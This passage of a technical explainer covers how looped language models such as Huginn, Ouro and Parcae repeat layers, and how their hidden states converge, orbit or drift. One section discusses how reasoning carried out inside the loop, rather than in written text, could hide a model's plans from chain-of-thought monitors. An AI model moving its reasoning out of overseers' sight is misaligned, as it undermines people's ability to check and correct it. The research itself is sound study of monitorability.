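# Hidden-state trajectories in recurrent-depth language models

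## How recurrent-depth language models work and what is disputed about them

A recurrent-depth language model, or looped language model, is a transformer that applies one block of its layers several times, with the same weights, before it predicts each piece of text. An ordinary transformer sends its input through a fixed stack of layers once. Repeating a block lets a small model carry out a long computation without extra parameters, and lets the user choose how long it runs. The model computes with vectors of numbers rather than text, and researchers can record and measure the sequence of intermediate states.

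Some researchers describe those states as a kind of silent reasoning, others as successive corrections to a single guess. The debate centres on Huginn-3.5B, a proof-of-concept model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained and described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025).

### From an ordinary transformer to Huginn

A language model turns each token of the prompt, a word or fragment of a word, into a vector of up to several thousand numbers and sends the vectors through its layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at any point in this process is called its hidden state. After the last layer, a prediction head converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The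 software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential operations the model can perform before it produces a token.

Huginn has three groups of layers. The prelude $P$ encodes the prompt once, the recurrent block $R$ repeats, and the coda $C$, which contains the prediction head, turns the last state into a prediction. For a prompt $x$ and $r$ recurrences, the computation is:

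$$e = P(x)$$

$$s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, r$$

$$p = C(s_r)$$

The preprint prints $R$ in the last line, evidently a slip, since its text gives that job to the coda.

The starting state $s_0$ is random noise, with one vector for each token. In the first recurrence, the block joins each token's noise vector to its encoding in $e$, and an adapter matrix compresses the pair back to the normal width. Four transformer layers then process the result to produce $s_1$. Each later recurrence repeats these steps with the latest state and the same $e$. These vectors are the model's latent states, and a token's trajectory is the sequence of its latent states. The loop normally starts from fresh noise for each new token, so what the model computed for earlier tokens reaches the new one through attention and the text.

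The block in this design does not receive the step number, so if Huginn's block behaves differently on its third pass than on its tenth, the difference must come from the state. Geiping and colleagues tried a version that did receive the step number and found that it could not extrapolate to other numbers of iterations.

The model has 3.5 billion parameters: about 1.5 billion in the prelude and coda, 1.5 billion in the recurrent block and 0.5 billion in the token embeddings. Each hidden state is a vector of 5,280 numbers. The model has eight physical layers, with two in the prelude, four in the recurrent block and two in the coda. When the recurrent block runs $r$ times, a token passes through $2 + 4r + 2$ layers, or 132 at $r = 32$. The model was trained on about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this took close to as much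 computation as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer.

### A training recipe without a convergence target

Geiping and colleagues did not train Huginn at one fixed depth. They drew $r$ at random for each small batch of text, from a distribution with a mean of 32 in which most draws fall below the mean and a few lie far above it. The loss was the usual one for language models, the error in predicting the next token, averaged over texts and depths:

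$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\, L\big(m_\theta(x, r), x'\big)$$

Here $m_\theta(x, r)$ is the model's output after $r$ recurrences, and $x'$ is the same text shifted by one token. To save memory, they computed gradients (which determine how training adjusts each weight) through only the last eight recurrences, whatever the value of $r$. The prelude still received updates at every training step, because its output enters the block at every recurrence.

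Much of the later discussion concerns whether the latent state settles at a fixed point, a state that another recurrence leaves unchanged: $s^* = R(e, s^*)$. Similarly, if you keep pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians, the display approaches 0.739 from any starting number and then stops changing.

Neither the random depth nor the truncated gradients in Huginn's training recipe directly require the hidden state to settle. The loss contains no term for the distance between successive states. Random depth penalises a model that predicts well after 32 recurrences and badly after 40, but the penalty applies to the predictions, so a state could keep circling or drifting as long as the coda mapped every point on its path to a good prediction. Truncated gradients improve only the last eight steps, from wherever the trajectory happens to be, and do not compare late states with early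 ones. Geiping and colleagues contrast this with deep equilibrium models, an older family whose training objective pushes the state towards a fixed point. Random depth does put some indirect pressure on the state to settle, because when the stopping time is unpredictable, reaching a good answer and staying there is an obvious way to do well.

The eight-step limit also makes long chains of hidden steps harder for the model to learn. In a run of 32 recurrences, no gradient links the final error to what the block wrote into the state at the fifth recurrence. Learning such chains is still possible because all recurrences share the same weights, so a step that training improves late in the run is also available earlier.

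The training recipe does not guarantee a model that benefits from recurrence, as two failed runs show. In the first, the hidden states of all tokens in a sequence became nearly identical and learning stalled. The second recovered from a similar start, but its predictions on held-out text were as good after one recurrence as after 32, because the block had learned to ignore the incoming state. The third run, with more normalisation inside each layer and a lower learning rate, produced a model that improved with further iterations. A block that ignores its incoming state, as in the second run, reaches a fixed point after a single pass, so reaching a fixed point is not by itself a sign of reasoning.

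### Loops that re-read the prompt and loops that carry it

Huginn's block receives the encoded prompt at every recurrence, which is called input injection. To illustrate its effect, consider a loop whose state is a single number. Each pass halves the state and adds $e$, which represents the encoded prompt, so $s_i = s_{i-1}/2 + e$. From any starting value, the state approaches 6 when $e = 3$ and 10 when $e = 5$. The limit depends on the prompt but not on the starting value, a property called path independence. If $e$ were supplied only as the starting value, the state would approach 0 for every prompt, and the information in the prompt would be lost.

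Geiping and colleagues make this argument more generally by comparing the loop to gradient descent, which has to use the data at each step to fit them. Real loops need not shrink their states as the toy loop does. But a loop that receives the prompt only once, which can be called a carry loop, has to stop early or keep separate destinations for separate prompts. Injection removes this constraint, and a loop that uses it can be called a re-read loop.

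Huginn is a re-read loop. So is *Parcae* (2026), a looped model that limits how strongly its injection parameters can stretch a vector, which keeps the states from growing without bound. A third group consists of retrofitted models, which began as ordinary transformers. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes one such conversion, which divides a one-billion-parameter model from the openly documented OLMo-2 family into an input stack, a shared core and an output stack, then continues training with randomly sampled depths. The target mean depths were 4, 8 and 32. McLeish and colleagues had earlier retrofitted pretrained models, including Llama and OLMo. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) likewise groups Huginn, the retrofitted series and Parcae as models that combine input injection with a random initial state.

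Ouro is the main carry loop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times Huginn's training data. Ouro has no separate prelude or coda. It repeats the entire stack of layers $\mathcal{M}^L$, up to four times in the released models, between the token embedding and the prediction head:

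$$F^{(t)} = \text{lmhead} \circ \underbrace{\mathcal{M}^L \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{M}^L}_{t \text{ times}} \circ \text{emb}$$

With $t = 1$, this is an ordinary transformer. The prompt enters through the embedding, and after that only the hidden states carry information about it. LoopUS, another looped model, is also a carry loop.

Differences between Huginn's trajectories and Ouro's may have causes other than re-reading the prompt. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that the two lineages differ in which layers repeat, whether the prompt returns, and how the recurrent state starts. Because comparisons between the published models confound these features, they trained a series of models that changes them separately. The number of iterations also differs. An Ouro trajectory has four points after the embedding, which are few points for judging whether it is settling.

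### Taking a prediction from any recurrence

The coda can process any latent state, not only the last. Applying it to $s_5$ gives the probabilities the model would have produced if the loop had stopped after five recurrences. These early predictions are meaningful in Huginn because the number of recurrences varied randomly during training, so the coda was trained on states from many points along the path. Predictions read from the middle layers of an ordinary transformer may not be meaningful, because its prediction head was trained only on the top layer's output.

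During Ouro's training, the prediction head operates after every loop, and each prediction contributes to the loss. A small component called an exit gate estimates the probability of stopping at each loop, which sets the weight of that loop's contribution. The loss also includes a term that favors spreading the probability across loops. Without it, Zhu and colleagues explain, training tends to push all the weight onto the final loop. Huginn has no exit gate, and its user can fix the number of recurrences in advance or stop when successive predictions barely change.

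An early prediction shows only which token the model would output next if the loop ended at that step. A state might also contain the result of a sub-calculation that is not a sensible next token, and the coda would not necessarily reveal it. Researchers therefore also use lenses, which translate intermediate states into scores over the vocabulary in other ways, and the choice of lens can affect what they find.

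### Three accounts of what the iterations do

Geiping and colleagues describe their model, Huginn, as "implicitly reasoning in latent space", and two of their more specific remarks frame the later dispute. In explaining why they built it, they write that reasoning over many iterations would permit "deep exploration of multiple directions simultaneously", a hope they stated before presenting any evidence about Huginn's states. Later, when they examine trajectories, they report that the model "deliberated" (their quotation marks) more over key parts of a question, meaning that on those tokens the state took more recurrences to come near the state it had after 128. They also found that some states circle or drift, and proposed that such motions might be used for computation. Slow convergence and elaborate motion are compatible with deliberation, but also with many other explanations.

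Zhu and colleagues describe Ouro's hidden states as a "latent chain of thought that progressively refines the representation". That phrase combines two ideas that lead to different predictions. To separate them, suppose a prompt reads "Ana had 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gave away 5, so the number of pencils left is", and the correct next token is 7. A person would first work out that Ana had 12 pencils and then subtract 5.

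According to the refinement hypothesis, the first few recurrences produce a rough guess at the final answer and the rest improve it. Early predictions might favour small numbers, with the probability of 7 rising as the changes between successive states shrink, and 12 need never appear. Hard tokens may take more recurrences than easy ones, but the number should depend on how poor the first guess was, not necessarily on the number of arithmetic steps.

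If the model instead used a serial latent chain of thought, the state should contain 12 before it contains 7, and this order should recur across many problems of the same form. A problem with four operations should need more recurrences than one with two. Stopping between the steps should leave the model with the intermediate result and no answer. The most demanding prediction is that changing the 12 in the state to 13 should change the output from 7 to 8. Without such a test, a 12 in the state might be a by-product that does not affect the answer. Theory provides little evidence on whether Huginn or Ouro works this way. Zhu and colleagues cite formal work that connects looping with the generation of latent thoughts, but a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them.

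The remaining hypothesis is search, the "multiple directions" of the Huginn paper. Early states would hold several candidate answers (perhaps 7, 12 and 17) or solution routes at once, and later recurrences would eliminate all but one. Search is the hardest of the three hypotheses to establish because every language model gives some probability to many possible next tokens, and refinement would also narrow this spread of probabilities. Evidence for search would have to show that the state represents the alternatives separately and that later recurrences compare them. For example, suppressing the leading candidate should cause another candidate that was already present to replace it.

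A model could well do more than one of these things, such as refining its guess for a routine word and working through a short chain of steps for a number. A settled state doesn't favour any of the hypotheses, because the state can stop changing after a finished calculation as well as after a refined guess. Researchers can distinguish the hypotheses by examining what the states contain, the order in which that content appears, and what happens when someone changes it.

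### Why it matters for oversight

Developers supervise AI systems partly by reading the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as text before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this can work because an ordinary transformer can do only so much computation between one token and the next, so a long series of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through the written text. Recurrent depth allows more computation between tokens, and the operator of a model like Huginn can increase it further at run time, so more of the reasoning can be missing from the transcript. The difference is one of degree, since the layers of an ordinary transformer are hidden too, and a looped model can still write out a chain of thought, as Huginn did in some of its mathematics tests. How much a monitor loses depends on which hypothesis is right. The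 loops hide little of interest if they only refine the prediction of the next word, but they could hide the steps of a plan if they carry out a serial chain of reasoning or a search.

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a looped architecture. Its article *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) discusses the security risks. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if the report was true, the looped design might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026). In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought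 monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra only as "reportedly" looped. Unwritten reasoning can also arise without looping. OpenAI's own study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a written chain, and so does better prediction of text in pretraining.

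## Observed shapes of the trajectories: convergence, orbits and drifts

The hidden states of most tokens in Huginn converge, while those of a few tokens orbit or drift over all the recurrences that researchers have recorded. Geiping and colleagues first showed these motions in plots of selected tokens from a few conversations. A later study counted them across a whole test set and found that orbits and drifts are rare.

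### Distance to the state after 128 recurrences

One way to follow a trajectory is to measure how far each state lies from the place where the trajectory ends. Geiping and colleagues ran the loop for 128 recurrences, four times the average depth in training, and used the last state as an approximate limit:

$$d_i = \lVert s_i - s^* \rVert, \qquad s^* = s_{128}$$

They charted this distance for the tokens of a conversation in which a user asks for help making a bomb from household items and mentions having been "really wronged" by someone at school. The distance shrinks at a different rate for each token. It shrinks especially slowly for "really wronged" and for the start of the model's reply, and for "school" it rises and falls along the way. The user's message also contains three dots in a row. These are identical tokens, but their distances change differently, so the path must depend on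 the context as well as the token. Training did not assign extra recurrences to particular words, since every token in a sequence received the same number. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) also found that Huginn's tokens converge at different depths, using a threshold of 2% change per recurrence.

The distance $d_i$ is zero at recurrence 128 by definition, so even a state that drifts steadily without stopping will appear to approach a limit. A slow decline in $d_i$ could therefore come from slow convergence or from drift, and telling them apart also requires the direction of movement.

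### How principal component plots work, and how they mislead

Nobody can draw a path through 5,280 dimensions, so Geiping and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the few directions along which a set of points varies most. The method subtracts the average point $\bar{s}$ and finds the direction $v_1$ with the largest variance. It then finds the direction $v_2$ with the largest remaining variance among those perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on. The coordinate of a state on component $j$ is

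$$z_{i,j} = v_j^\top (s_i - \bar{s})$$

Plotting two of these coordinates against each other projects the path onto a plane. Geiping and colleagues pooled the states of all tokens in a conversation at all recurrences, computed the components once, and plotted selected tokens in three panels: components 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6.

Such a picture leaves out the other 5,274 dimensions. A closed loop in one panel could be a corkscrew that advances in a direction outside the plot, and a circle seen edge-on looks like a straight line. Because the tokens are pooled, the leading components partly capture differences between tokens. In the Huginn plots, for example, the tokens of the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message) form a separate group in the first two components. A single token's path can be tiny on that scale and still fill a panel when enlarged.

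PCA can also produce patterns from noise. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives what happens to a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a random direction. For a walk of $n$ steps in many dimensions, the coordinate on component $k$ at step $t$ is approximately

$$z_{t,k} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}} \cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

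where $\lambda_k$ measures the variation along that component. On the first component, the walk seems to glide from one end to the other. The first two components together trace a parabola, and higher pairs can trace curves that cross themselves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these curves, although it contained no drift and no oscillation.

Other researchers have met the same problem with real data. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) found that PCA assigns most of a random walk's variance to a single dimension. As a check, it suggests computing the components from the first half of the walk and applying them to the second half, where the apparent preference for one direction largely disappears. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), each component in such "phantom oscillations" typically has its own frequency,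 and the slower components explain more of the variance. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) treated a turning point in a PCA plot as meaningful only because a separate measurement, the model's loss on unfamiliar data, showed a matching trend.

The formula does not carry over directly to Huginn. It describes components computed from one random walk, whereas Geiping and colleagues pooled many trajectories, and Huginn adds no fresh noise after the starting state. A state that circles many times at one frequency would also look different from a phantom oscillation. The apparent drifts are more open to doubt, because a random walk also produces a smooth glide along its first component. Measuring the trajectories in the full space, without a projection, avoids the problem for both orbits and drifts.

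### Orbits, sliders and repeated starts

The best-known orbit comes from a question in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, about how many dozens of eggs Claire will eat in four weeks if she makes a 3-egg omelette every morning. The state for the token "3" quickly begins to circle in all three panels. Geiping and colleagues also saw orbits on words such as "makes" and "thinks", which they describe as determining the structure of the response. In a question about Goethe's *Faust*, the states for simple tokens, such as the pieces of the name "Goethe", converged to a fixed point without orbiting.

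The example of a slider is "wrong", the first part of "wronged" in the bomb question. Its state noticeably drifts in a single direction.

To test for path independence, Geiping and colleagues restarted the loop from up to five random states and plotted the paths together. The paths soon joined the same fixed point, orbit or drift. Some of these plots cover the first 40 components, so the agreement extends well beyond the six directions in the main figures. This is good evidence that the shapes come from the prompt and the trained weights rather than the random starting state.

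The test covered only a few conversations, and all the starting states came from the noise distribution used in training, so it did not show what happens after an unusual start. Path independence is also a weaker property for an orbit than for a fixed point, because two runs can follow the same orbit but be at different points on it when the recurrence stops. The coda would then receive different states.

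Geiping and colleagues suggested possible functions for both motions but did not test them. They wrote that the model could use a slider to count recurrences. A counter might be useful to a block that does not receive the step number, but the count alone would not tell the model how many steps remain, because it does not know in advance when the loop will stop. It is also unclear why the token "wrong" would need a counter when most other tokens have no visible one. Testing the idea would require reading the recurrence number from the state's position along the drift, then moving the state along that line to see whether the block behaves as if more or fewer recurrences had passed.

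Researchers have compared Huginn's orbits to the periodic patterns found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic. Some of those models represent each number as an angle on a circle and add numbers by adding angles. The resemblance is loose, because the circle in those models is made up of the positions of different numbers, while Huginn's orbit is the path of a single token, "3", over successive iterations. If the orbit encoded the quantity, changing 3 to 4 in the question should change the orbit's position, size or speed in a regular way, and altering the orbit should change the answer. Huginn also shows orbits on the tokens "makes" and "thinks", which suggests that any function the orbits have is not specific to numbers.

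### How often trajectories fail to settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set, for Huginn and for a retrofitted Llama model. They avoided projections. For each token, they took the state after each of 128 recurrences and computed its cosine similarity to the final state:

$$c_i = \frac{s_i \cdot s_{128}}{\lVert s_i \rVert \, \lVert s_{128} \rVert}$$

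This equals 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The resulting series of numbers goes through these rules in order:

1. If at least 90% of the similarities are 0.95 or higher, the token counts as having reached a fixed point. The 0.95 comes from a chosen threshold of 0.05.
2. For the remaining tokens, the algorithm fits a straight line to the series, subtracts it, and tapers the ends of what is left so that they do not create false frequencies. A Fourier transform then splits the series into waves and finds the strongest one. If that wave completes at least two cycles and swings by at least 0.05 from peak to trough, the token counts as an orbit.
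3. If there is no such wave but the fitted line rises by more than 0.05 over the series, the token counts as a slider.
4. Anything else counts as unknown.

The frequency rule works because an orbiting token's final state is a point on the orbit, so the similarity rises towards 1 whenever the state passes near that point and falls as the state moves away. For a slider, the similarity keeps rising as the state nears its last recorded position.

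The system prompt affected the result, so Blayney and colleagues ran the test with several. One was the long "persona" prompt used for the original orbit plots, which describes the model as Huginn, a careful, deliberate and methodical assistant. Another was the one-sentence prompt about mathematical reasoning that Geiping and colleagues used to get their GSM8K benchmark scores. As a control, Blayney and colleagues replaced every token of the persona prompt with a meaningless padding token, which kept the prompt's length but removed its content.

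| Model and system prompt | Tokens that did not settle | Tokens in an orbit | Questions with at least one unsettled token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, no system prompt | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.76% |
| Huginn, short mathematics prompt | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Huginn, long persona prompt | 0.14% | 0.13% | 2.81% |
| Huginn, persona replaced by padding | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.83% |
| Retrofitted Llama, no system prompt | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.08% |
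| Retrofitted Llama, the other prompts | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Without a system prompt, about one Huginn token in 5,000 failed to settle. The persona prompt raised this to about one in 700, which helps explain why orbits were easy to find in the original plots. Padding raised the rate much less and produced far fewer orbits than the persona did, so something in the persona's wording must contribute to the effect, not just its length. The comparison did not include an equally long prompt on an unrelated subject, so it does not establish that the talk of deliberation is responsible. The zeros for the retrofitted model are rounded, as one of the 1,319 test questions did produce an orbit, with a complicated mixture of frequencies.

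These counts indicate that Huginn does not usually depend on large orbits to do arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, more than 97% of the questions contained no unsettled token with the persona prompt, and more than 99% contained none with the short prompt from the benchmark runs. A large orbit might still do something useful on the rare tokens where it appears.

The first rule counts smaller orbits as fixed points. Suppose a state moves in a circle, in a plane perpendicular to the line from the origin to the circle's centre. If the radius is about 16% of the centre's distance from the origin, two opposite points on the circle still have a similarity of 0.95, so a token could go round it forever and be classified as a fixed point. Conversely, a state that converges late may miss the 90% mark and get one of the other labels.

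Blayney and colleagues warn that the absolute rates vary significantly with the settings, which they chose by looking at trajectories and checking that the labels matched their intuition. Across the settings they tried, unsettled tokens remained rare, and the persona prompt made them more common. The figure of 0.02% is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate of how common large, lasting motion is.

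### Orbits inside the recurrent block

The trajectories described so far contain only the states at the end of the recurrent block. Blayney and colleagues also recorded the states between the block's four layers. A settled token's state still changes from layer to layer, but each layer has its own fixed point, so the state goes through the same four points in the same order on every pass. They call this a cyclic trajectory. It differs from an orbit, in which the state at the end of the block also changes from one pass to the next.

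In plots for the omelette question redrawn to include the intermediate layers, the tokens that orbited at the end of the block also orbited in the layers inside it. Those tokens therefore have a fast cycle through the layers and a slower one over many recurrences.

Across the whole test set, the classifier often labelled a token as an orbit in one layer and a fixed point in another. The two labels are very unlikely to both be exactly right. Blayney and colleagues prove that when the whole block reaches a fixed point, so does every layer in it, and a layer's output would not normally stay constant while its input keeps changing. Most likely, the state keeps moving in every layer, but the movement falls below the threshold in some of them. Some of the tokens listed as settled in the table are therefore probably in small orbits.

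On the question with the largest orbit, the share of attention heads that concentrate on the first token varied somewhat as the state moved around the orbit. The other attention measures, including how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, stayed roughly constant. At this coarse level, the model processes an orbiting token in much the same way on every pass.

### Later measurements of settling

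Several studies have measured convergence without sorting tokens into shapes. Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, ran Huginn for 32 recurrences and four sizes of Parcae for 15, on 1,000 text sequences of 2,048 tokens each. They computed the average relative change from one recurrence to the next:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert s_i - s_{i-1} \rVert}{\lVert s_{i-1} \rVert}\right]$$

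They did the same for the attention patterns, the tables of weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Both kinds of change shrank with depth in all the models. The three smaller Parcae models, with up to 770 million parameters, settled quickly, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version settled more slowly.

Small steps do not prove that a state has settled. If successive steps have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, all in the same direction, the state eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started. Ouro behaves somewhat like this. When Blayney and colleagues ran it for 128 loops, though it was trained for four, its steps became small but its state did not reach a fixed point. Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama came close to their final states early and stayed there, which is much stronger evidence of settling than shrinking steps. The next section discusses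 why the models differ.

Convergence can also be measured in the vectors used for attention. From each token's state, the model computes a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give that token, and a value, which is the vector they then receive. Both stop changing when the state does. A looped model ordinarily stores a separate set of keys and values for every recurrence. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relative change in Huginn's stored vectors fell from 0.54 early in the loop to 0.014 at the end of 32 recurrences. The study replaced Huginn's random starting state with one fixed by the text, so these figures describe a slightly altered model. *Looped Latent Attention* (O'Neill and Reid, 2026) also reports that Huginn's keys and values approach a fixed point, and that the values take longer than the keys.

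O'Neill and Reid then showed how repetitive these paths are. One attention head in Huginn produces a key of 96 numbers at each recurrence, or 3,072 numbers per token over 32 recurrences. They compressed each series of keys into 64 numbers, fewer than a single key contains, and each series of values into 128. When Huginn used the reconstructed keys and values, its most likely next token was unchanged in 95.4% of cases. The compression was linear and needed no training beyond a set of example activations. The keys and values that later tokens read from an earlier one are therefore largely related across recurrences. The result is weaker evidence about the token's own state, which could contain information that its keys and values do not pass on.

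Prairie and colleagues went further and made every recurrence read only the keys and values that earlier tokens had produced in their last recurrence. Huginn's average score on 22 tasks fell only from 40.97 to 40.53. O'Neill and Reid made the same kind of substitution in Ouro, whose hidden states do not settle, and the smaller model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 79% to zero.

The Parcae models gave mixed evidence on path independence. After the substitution, the final states of the two smallest models moved by less than 2% of their length. Those of the 770-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models moved by 135% and 178%, so these models had settled in very different states, and their predictions got worse. Prairie and colleagues traced the worse predictions to the first layer in the first recurrence. When they kept the original keys and values for that step, the predictions recovered. In a fully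 path-independent model, a disturbance confined to the first recurrence should fade as the loop continues. In these two models it led to a different final state, at least over the eight recurrences measured. A model that reaches a fixed point therefore may not reach the same one from every start, and the few restarts that Geiping and colleagues plotted for Huginn would not necessarily reveal an effect of this kind.

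### Shrinking steps and slow spirals

A state can converge along a straight line or a curve. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, studied this in their own small model, which is about the size of GPT-2, with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Unlike Huginn, it has three loops in sequence. Layer 4 repeats by itself, then layers 5 and 6 repeat as a pair, then layer 7 repeats by itself. For each loop, they recorded the step $\Delta^{(k)} = x^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}$, its length, and the cosine of the angle between consecutive steps. A cosine of 1 means that the state keeps moving in the same direction, and 0 means that it turns by a right angle.

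The steps became much shorter within five to ten passes. In the later stages of training, the cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, a turn of roughly 50 to 60 degrees at every step. Pappone and colleagues describe the steps as increasingly orthogonal and the path as a spiral around a nearby point. The steps still share much of their direction, since fully orthogonal steps would have a cosine of 0. The two scales in the paper's title are the small refinements within each loop and the larger shifts from one loop to the next. Huginn has only one recurrent block, so only the smaller scale has a direct counterpart in that model.

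They used this geometry to decide when to stop a loop. Their rule stops it once the difference between consecutive steps, $\lVert \Delta^{(k)} - \Delta^{(k-1)} \rVert$, has been small twice in a row. Relaxing the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality, whereas a rule based on step length alone did worse at loose thresholds. They argue that step length can level off while the state is still turning, but this does not fully explain the advantage. Two equally long steps at an angle of 60 degrees differ by a vector of the same length, so on a steady orbit that turns 60 degrees per step, both rules compare the same value with their thresholds. The new rule could also stop a slider that is still moving at constant speed in a straight line, since its consecutive steps are identical.

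Pappone and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their study. They observed the states without intervening, used one small model, and averaged over tokens. With averaging, a cosine of 0.6 could come from tokens that all spiral, or from a mix of tokens that go straight and tokens that turn sharply.

Spirals also complicate the reading of Huginn's orbits. Let $\delta_i$ be the distance and direction of a state from its resting place, and suppose that each recurrence turns it by an angle $\omega$ and multiplies its length by $\rho$:

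$$\delta_{i+1} = \rho \, Q_\omega \, \delta_i$$

where $Q_\omega$ is a rotation. If $\rho$ is exactly 1, the state circles forever. If $\rho$ is 0.99, it is on its way to a fixed point, but after 128 recurrences it still has 28% of its original radius and would look much like an orbit. With no rotation and the same $\rho$, the state would creep along a straight line and resemble a slider. A run of 128 recurrences cannot always separate lasting motion from slow convergence.

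Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, point out that an oscillation may support the computation, or may be a slowly fading remnant that delays settling after the rest of the state has converged. They tested this in small looped models for puzzles such as Sudoku by removing the oscillating part of the state once, near the solution, and letting the loop continue. In one of these models, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, the oscillation first helped find the answer and later only delayed settling. After the removal, the state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same, but performance fell when they suppressed the oscillation earlier and persistently, before the output had stabilised.

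## Why the states settle: theory and controlled tests of stability

Most hidden states in Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted models approach a fixed point, although no term in the training loss rewards this. How strongly each recurrence carries forward the previous state seems to explain much of this convergence. Researchers have tested this explanation on untrained networks and on small models built to differ only in this respect.

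### Shrinking, turning and stretching

Suppose each recurrence multiplies the distance between a state and its fixed point by a factor $q$. After $n$ recurrences, a fraction $q^n$ of the distance remains. If $q = 0.5$, the distance falls below 2% of its starting value in 6 recurrences. If $q = 0.9$, this takes 38 recurrences. If $q = 0.99$, it takes 390, about three times the 128 recurrences over which Blayney and colleagues looked for sliders.

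In two dimensions, a recurrence that also turns the displacement $\delta_i$ from the fixed point produces the spirals and orbits described earlier:

$$\delta_{i+1} = q \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega & -\sin\omega \\ \sin\omega & \cos\omega \end{pmatrix} \delta_i$$

With $q = 0.8$ and a turn of 60 degrees per recurrence, a displacement of (1, 0) becomes (0.40, 0.69) after one recurrence and (−0.32, 0.55) after two. After six, it points in its original direction again, with 26% of its original length. With $q = 1$, it would return to exactly (1, 0).

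A function is a contraction if it brings every pair of points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start. A block that met this condition would therefore converge and be path-independent, but trained loops often settle without meeting it. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies the theorem to an image classifier that updates its state in a loop. A single pass through that loop can stretch a displacement, yet all 3,456 test runs converged. In *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026) also found convergence despite stretching in some small models that solve Sudoku puzzles.

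Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, gives a matrix that shows how a loop can stretch and still settle:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix turns the displacement (0, 1) into (5, 0.9), which is about five times as long. If you keep multiplying by the matrix, the length peaks at about 19 around the tenth step, then shrinks, and from step 55 on it is below its starting value.

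The long-run outcome depends on the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged, and a pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a rotation. The spectral radius is $q$ for the rotation matrix above multiplied by $q$, and 0.9 for Buehlmaier's matrix. If the spectral radius is below 1, repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every vector to zero, even if some vectors grow first.

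Close to a fixed point, a transformer block is approximately linear. A small displacement $\delta_i$ from that point becomes $\delta_{i+1} \approx J\delta_i$ after one iteration, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of the block's derivatives at the fixed point. If the spectral radius of $J$ is below 1, nearby states return to the fixed point, but states that start far away may go elsewhere.

### Deep equilibrium models

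Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models in 2019. These networks take their output from the fixed point itself. A numerical solver searches for a state $z^*$ that satisfies $z^* = f(z^*, x)$ for the input $x$, and it need not follow the path that plain repetition of $f$ would take. Training differentiates this equation with respect to the weights $\theta$:

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

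The formula involves only the fixed point, so training can ignore how the solver reached it. A deep equilibrium model also needs the input as an argument of $f$, for the same reason that a re-read loop does.

Huginn inherited the repeated block and the injected input from this family, but not the solver. Labovich (2026) notes in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that a deep equilibrium model converges because its solver enforces convergence, whereas a looped transformer converges only if its architecture and weights make it do so.

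### How much of the old state survives

*Parcae* separates the part of the update that simply copies the old state from the part that the layers compute:

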